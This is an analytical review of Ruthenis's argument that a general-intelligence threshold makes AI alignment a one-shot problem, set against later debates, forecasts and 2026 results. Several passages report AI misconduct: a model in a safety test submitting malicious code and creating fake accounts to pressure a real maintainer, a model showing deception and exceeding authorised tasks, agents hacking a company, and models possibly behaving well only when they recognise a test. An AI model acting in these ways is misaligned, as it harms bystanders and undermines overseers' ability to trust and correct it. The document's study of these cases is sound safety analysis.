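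Another reader, who had written a post on "value learning", rejected the claim that an AI must be given exactly the right values. In value learning, an AI is given the goal of finding out what humans value and acting on it. It would need only a passable initial idea of human values, provided that it didn't kill everyone while learning the rest. The reader argued that an AI too poor at weighing evidence to do this would not be superhuman at science either, and that developers would have to get only about one paragraph of instructions right. That is much less to specify, but they would still have to make the AI adopt the paragraph as its goal, and Ruthenis's main worry is that training gives no reliable way to do so.

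A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* disputed the claim that an AI capable of advanced engineering must also be capable of deception. The commenter noted that mathematicians have higher rates of diagnosed autism than the general population, and that many autistic people find it harder to work out what others falsely believe. Another reader replied that such mathematicians can still reason about lies, for example in logic puzzles, and could construct a careful lie if they had to. Ruthenis guessed that these mathematicians lack some social instincts that other people pick up automatically, and compensate by reasoning deliberately. He expected an AGI to do the same more easily, since it could rewrite more of its own mind.

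The human case shows that someone can be excellent at mathematics and have little practice at deceiving people, but it doesn't show that they couldn't learn. The time a weak AGI takes to learn could still matter a great deal, because developers could study the AGI during that time.

The broadest objection came from a commenter who compared the essay to a Jenga tower of blog posts resting on other blog posts. The commenter said that a tower of more than ten blocks would probably fall even with 90 percent confidence in each one. Ten independent claims, each 90 percent likely, have about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of all being true. Ruthenis replied that he had drawn on a wealth of evidence about human thought and behaviour, and that many parts of his model were only "one storey tall". He planned to collect psychology papers to support them.

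The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the conclusion needs all of them. Ruthenis derives most of his claims from a single premise, so they tend to be true or false together, and he gives alternative reasons why developers might waste a weak AGI. The same arithmetic also weakens the optimists' case, as the commenter accepted. Another reader's hopes depended on three things, all of which that reader considered necessary: safely containing a slightly superhuman AGI, near-misses frightening the AI companies into more caution, and useful experiments that didn't fool the researchers. If each had an independent 70 percent chance, the plan would succeed about a third of the time.

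### Can failures that kill nobody teach enough?

Many researchers accept that there will be a first critical try and still expect to learn a great deal before it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) agreed with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on that try. He objected that Yudkowsky often went from this to claiming that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Sam Marks, commenting on Christiano's post, added that AIs might try to deceive people before becoming good at it, which would give researchers some chances to iterate.

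Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, gives the moon landing as an example of a complex technical feat that succeeded on the first try, after engineers had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. He defines the first critical try in terms of the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. An AI could therefore reach general intelligence, Ruthenis's threshold, years before it was strong enough to take over, and researchers could learn from its failures in the meantime.

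By early 2026 some researchers had become much more confident. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He writes that the problem has turned out milder than people feared, since "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". In his view, no new model will gain a decisive advantage, because new models are expensive, improve relatively slowly during training and have so far followed a smooth trend. Transformer also quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, arguing that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. But Leike also said researchers were still working "on easy mode", because the models weren't really superhuman yet.

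Yudkowsky replies that earlier tries teach something, but not enough. In *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he describes the Mars Observer, a NASA space probe launched in 1992. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers on Earth. It still lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked and built up during eleven months in space, and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions.

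His other main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. The French had studied the lessons of fighting Germany before, but they expected an attack through the Ardennes forest to be slow enough for their own troops to get there in time. The Germans came through faster, and France fell in 1940 with no chance to rebuild its defences. Yudkowsky argues that the change from a safe AI to one that could kill everyone will be far greater than the change from a test chamber to space. An AI may also behave differently once it can win, just as someone who repays a loan of ten dollars may not repay a billion.

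Readers of *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* pointed out that each side in a war gets only one chance, and one side often wins. Others said that hardly anyone disputes the value of experiments, and that the disagreement is about how much their lessons will carry over. Historical examples can't settle that, because practice was enough for the moon landing but not for the Mars Observer, and neither case gives the odds for AI. One reader proposed that something is a first try to the degree that it differs from all previous tries combined. Ruthenis's threshold would make the first AGI unlike anything before it in the way that matters most for alignment. If his critics are right that generality grows by degrees, researchers could still learn a lot about a dangerous AI from the ones that come just before it.

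## Language models as a test of the argument

Ruthenis had to explain how GPT-4 could write essays and code on request without being generally intelligent. He gives the example of a prompt that states that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj. An LLM answers 2, although its training data almost certainly never used that word as a variable. Ruthenis supposes that training has built something like a template inside the network, with slots for a variable's name and value, and that the model fills in the slots. On this account, the model picks up a new fact from the prompt, but only in a way that training prepared.

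In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis suggests that LLMs do everything by combining problem-solving modules learned in training. He imagines these modules arranged in trees. In the mathematics tree, a module for learning a variable's name sits near the bottom, below one for arithmetic equations, then one for equations of any kind, with mathematical reasoning near the top. Other trees cover physics, philosophy and literary analysis. Asked to ponder the meaning of life as Genghis Khan, a model would combine what it has stored about him with what it has stored about thirteenth-century thought. Such combinations would cover almost any prompt, but only training could add a module. Ruthenis therefore describes LLMs as having plenty of crystallised intelligence (stored knowledge and skills) but no fluid intelligence (the ability to work out something new).

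Ruthenis saw that this would be hard to test. A model that has mastered a hundred board games may play a new one well because the new one resembles a mixture of the others. He granted that enough modules would eventually add up to general intelligence, but suspected that this would take prohibitive amounts of data and computing power. His evidence from the models' behaviour was mostly that their ideas felt "stale" and included no scientific breakthroughs. One commenter thought a good test would show that LLMs already have modest fluid intelligence, and that it would rise continuously.

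Ruthenis put the chance that GPT-4 was already a weak AGI below 2 percent. He was almost certain that a network of GPT-4's type could contain the general algorithm, but about 70 percent confident that current training methods, or obvious tweaks to them, would not find it. He called the last claim his weakest. He expected AGI within ten years, after a design breakthrough about as large as the invention of the transformer. If LLMs do become AGI, he will have been wrong about LLMs, but there could still be a threshold.

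### Discoveries from old knowledge

In the comments, Ruthenis considered training an AI on everything people knew up to some date and asking it for later discoveries. He saw problems whether the gap between the cutoff and the discoveries was short or long. Over a short gap, most of the necessary thinking may already be in the record. An LLM has read both the physics and the biology, so it might find a result by combining an idea from each, even if no single expert knows both. A biologist would have to work out the physics from scratch. Over a long gap, such as 1940 to 2020, success would take genius, which most people lack even though they are generally intelligent. An AI that passed might already be too dangerous to test.

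His best version of the test uses an obscure branch of mathematics with few practical applications, so that the AI can't absorb it indirectly from other material. The testers would lead the AI step by step through the discoveries made after the cut-off date. Each step would be small, but there would be too many to make at once, so the AI could reach the end only by storing and reusing ideas it had just invented. This is a good design because it tests whether the AI can build on new concepts without also requiring it to be brilliant.

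Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test, according to an October 2026 report in The Free Press Journal. The test is whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Both of Ruthenis's objections apply. By 1911, Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, so a system that succeeded might have done so by combining known ideas. A failure would prove little, since hardly any physicist in 1911 could have derived the theory either.

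### Ruthenis's later forecasts

By December 2023 some researchers were arguing that LLMs showed no sign of the hidden scheming that pessimists feared. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis agreed with them about LLMs and concluded that they were not the kind of system the pessimists had in mind. He wrote that developers could make LLMs a thousand times larger with the same training setup without them becoming agents or ending the world. For the same reason, LLMs would never invent a new field of science.

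One commenter objected that AIs don't have to be smarter than people to be transformative. Perfectly aligned AIs with human abilities, running cheaply at a hundred times human speed, could do far more alignment research in a year than people had ever done. The commenter also saw about a 15 percent chance of AIs that could automate research but do serious planning only in writing that people could read. Ruthenis thought the idea of a system that could automate all research without being able to plan towards outcomes was incoherent, but in the commenter's scenario the system would plan, and people could see it doing so. Another reader thought this hope was fragile, because ordinary training would reward AIs for concealing some of their reasoning, and developers would eventually find something more efficient than written thought.

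Another critic objected to the comparison with humans. Ruthenis had reasoned that humans are the only general intelligences we know, and that they plot and fight over small differences in values. But most people also care about others and don't try to destroy the world, so the comparison could just as well be reassuring. Deciding between these conclusions would require showing that the same mechanism produces the behaviour in people and in AIs.

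Ruthenis conceded that he might have given in to a desire for "hot-take clickbait titles". He kept the narrower claim that the algorithms inside current models may lack something central to an AGI's thinking, so nobody can safely infer an AGI's limits from theirs. This is a reasonable warning against extrapolating, but it gives no reason to expect that an AGI will be different.

Ruthenis made his most detailed forecasts in March 2025, in *A Bear Case*. He put the probability of the overall picture at about 80 percent. He expected larger models to bring "meaningless benchmark jumps" and small improvements in everyday use. Training models to reason would help mainly where answers are easy to check, and the resulting tools would fail outside the tasks they were trained on. Reports of AIs making discoveries by themselves would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. By the 2030s, LLMs would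 be useful tools throughout the economy but would not have led to AGI. Someone would probably find a different approach to AGI in the 2030s, and by default everyone would die within a year of that.

He made an exception for mathematics. He did not expect longer chains of reasoning to lead to "math being solved", but if they did, he wrote, he could not estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might fail too. He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with automatically checkable answers, by the end of 2025. This was too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the year's result as 40.7 percent and the median forecast as 40 percent.

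In a footnote to his September 2025 *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis was still bearish on LLMs. But he gave some weight to worlds in which they progressed quickly, and he thought AIs superintelligent only at mathematics would probably come first in those worlds. That is hard to reconcile with his 2023 view that an AI specialised in mathematics would be either useless or generally dangerous. As of late March 2026, his profile page listed no full-length post after 26 September 2025, so these are his last forecasts to compare with the year's results.

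### New mathematics

Unsolved problems are a rough substitute for Ruthenis's test, since no training data contains their answers. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the problem simple to explain and mathematically deep. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found a counterexample to the conjecture. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes a mathematician who took the result as proof that AI can have "original ingenious ideas".

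A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, appeared in July. The conjecture is that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that people could check the counterexample extremely quickly but would have been very unlikely to find it by brute force. Roytburg (2026) reported the profession's unease in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. In November 2026, mathematicians also used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

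Ruthenis can still argue that these systems were combining known ideas. People had posed the questions, and a proof or counterexample is the kind of answer that can be checked during training. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, said of the unit distance result that AI was helping people explore "the cathedral of mathematics" they had built over the centuries. This fits the view that AI searches existing knowledge better than any person can but doesn't found new fields.

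But his forecast about misleading reports has failed. He had dismissed earlier discoveries partly because scientists gave the AI a problem they knew to be easy and then picked the right answer from its suggestions. A conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for eighty years was not an easy target. In the case described in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, nobody needed to steer the model. A single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro produced the solution, apparently by a method nobody had used on such problems, so it is hard to call such ideas stale.

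News of successes is a poor guide to how often AI fails. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, which Bloom had chosen from 652 for their interest and difficulty. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent, or about two problems. Epoch AI published *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) on 1 September, before the Riemann proof. AI could by then produce important new mathematics, but it had not "solved" mathematics in the sense of being able to settle any question people gave it. Ruthenis never defined "solved", so it is unclear exactly when his exception would apply.

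These results are a bigger problem for Ruthenis's view that a limited AI is either useless or dangerous. If the 2026 systems fall short of AGI, then systems below the threshold can do original research. If they are AGIs, people have spent months using and studying them without a catastrophe. He could reply that they are weak AGIs, which his essay allows for, but then there is a period in which people can learn from such systems, and it is long enough to use.

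### Jump or slope

Readers of *A Bear Case* had argued about whether one breakthrough could change the pace of AI so much. One pointed to a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 21 separate innovations had cut the time fifteenfold. The same reader roughly calculated that the rate of improvement would have to rise about eightfold for a breakthrough in about 2033 to lead to a takeover within a year, after little progress in the meantime. The arrival of transformers had changed that rate by less than a factor of two. Ruthenis replied that he had been discussing how designs change, and that a new kind of design can start out only slightly better than the old one. This is true of many technologies, but such a small initial advantage makes an abrupt jump in ability less likely.

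In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

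METR also examined internal data from Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Ruthenis's critics had pointed to this feedback loop in 2023 when they asked why a new one should be so much stronger. So far the loop has sped up gradual progress. Even forecasters who expected fast progress have had trouble keeping up. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that a January prediction of the year's software time horizon looked clearly too conservative by early March.

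Ruthenis distrusted METR's measurements in 2025 because the tasks were much tidier than real work. One reader of his post suggested letting models take jobs on freelancing platforms, and thought the models available then would do very badly. The Remote Labor Index is a similar test. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent for two other leading models.

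This is strong evidence against the prediction that LLM agents would fail whenever they left familiar tasks, though the best of them still fell short on more than half of the projects. It is weaker evidence against a threshold. On Ruthenis's account, progress could be smooth until the general algorithm takes control, so he could see a steady curve whether or not a jump lay ahead. The smooth trend should lower his confidence in a threshold mainly if he accepts that today's models are generally intelligent.

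### Does ability bring scheming?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an accident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

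The institute replayed the scenario and published its findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. This resembles Ruthenis's worry about trained-in values, since the model could recognise the harm and still attack. It also fits his belief that the ability to achieve difficult goals comes with the ability to deceive.

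But the model deceived people while pursuing a task its testers had set, not secretly pursuing aims of its own, and it did so clumsily enough for people to notice. Ruthenis had feared that developers would overlook the small change that made an LLM dangerous. Developers did change how they trained LLMs, so his assurance about scaling them up doesn't cover today's agents, but people noticed the dangerous behaviour that followed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) mentions another case from the same summer as the Mythos one, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

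Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replay, which suggests that more capable models don't necessarily misbehave more. They also said more often that they were being tested. An optimist can credit better training, while a pessimist can suspect that the models behave well when they recognise a test. We can't tell from the published attack rates which explanation is right.

### Repairing models, and getting their help

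OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had shown more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks people authorised. Nobody died as a result, and OpenAI iterated in the ordinary way, releasing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Ruthenis, however, predicted that such repairs would stop working only once the general algorithm took control. The episode therefore supports his critics only to the extent that GPT-6.1 Astra resembles future systems that will be strong enough to take over. It does show that a commercial developer will sometimes delay a model because of an alignment test, and any plan based on iteration depends on developers being willing to do that.

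His claim that AI can't help with alignment research looks weaker than it did in 2023. He had ruled out any original contribution from a safe system, but systems that people can use without disaster now contribute to mathematics and AI development. The remaining obstacle, which he stressed in *A Bear Case*, is that training works best where answers are easy to check. A computer can verify a proof in Lean, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a plan would keep a superintelligence aligned.

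Ruthenis has suggested a way to narrow that gap. The *Research Agenda* aims for an AI that contains a detailed, readable model of the world but no agent acting on it. If mathematical AIs advance quickly, he writes, researchers could formally state the theory behind this project and hand it to those AIs, reducing years of mathematics to almost no time. He doesn't count on this, but if it happened, a system short of a dangerous AGI would be doing a large part of the alignment work, which he called impossible in his 2023 essay.
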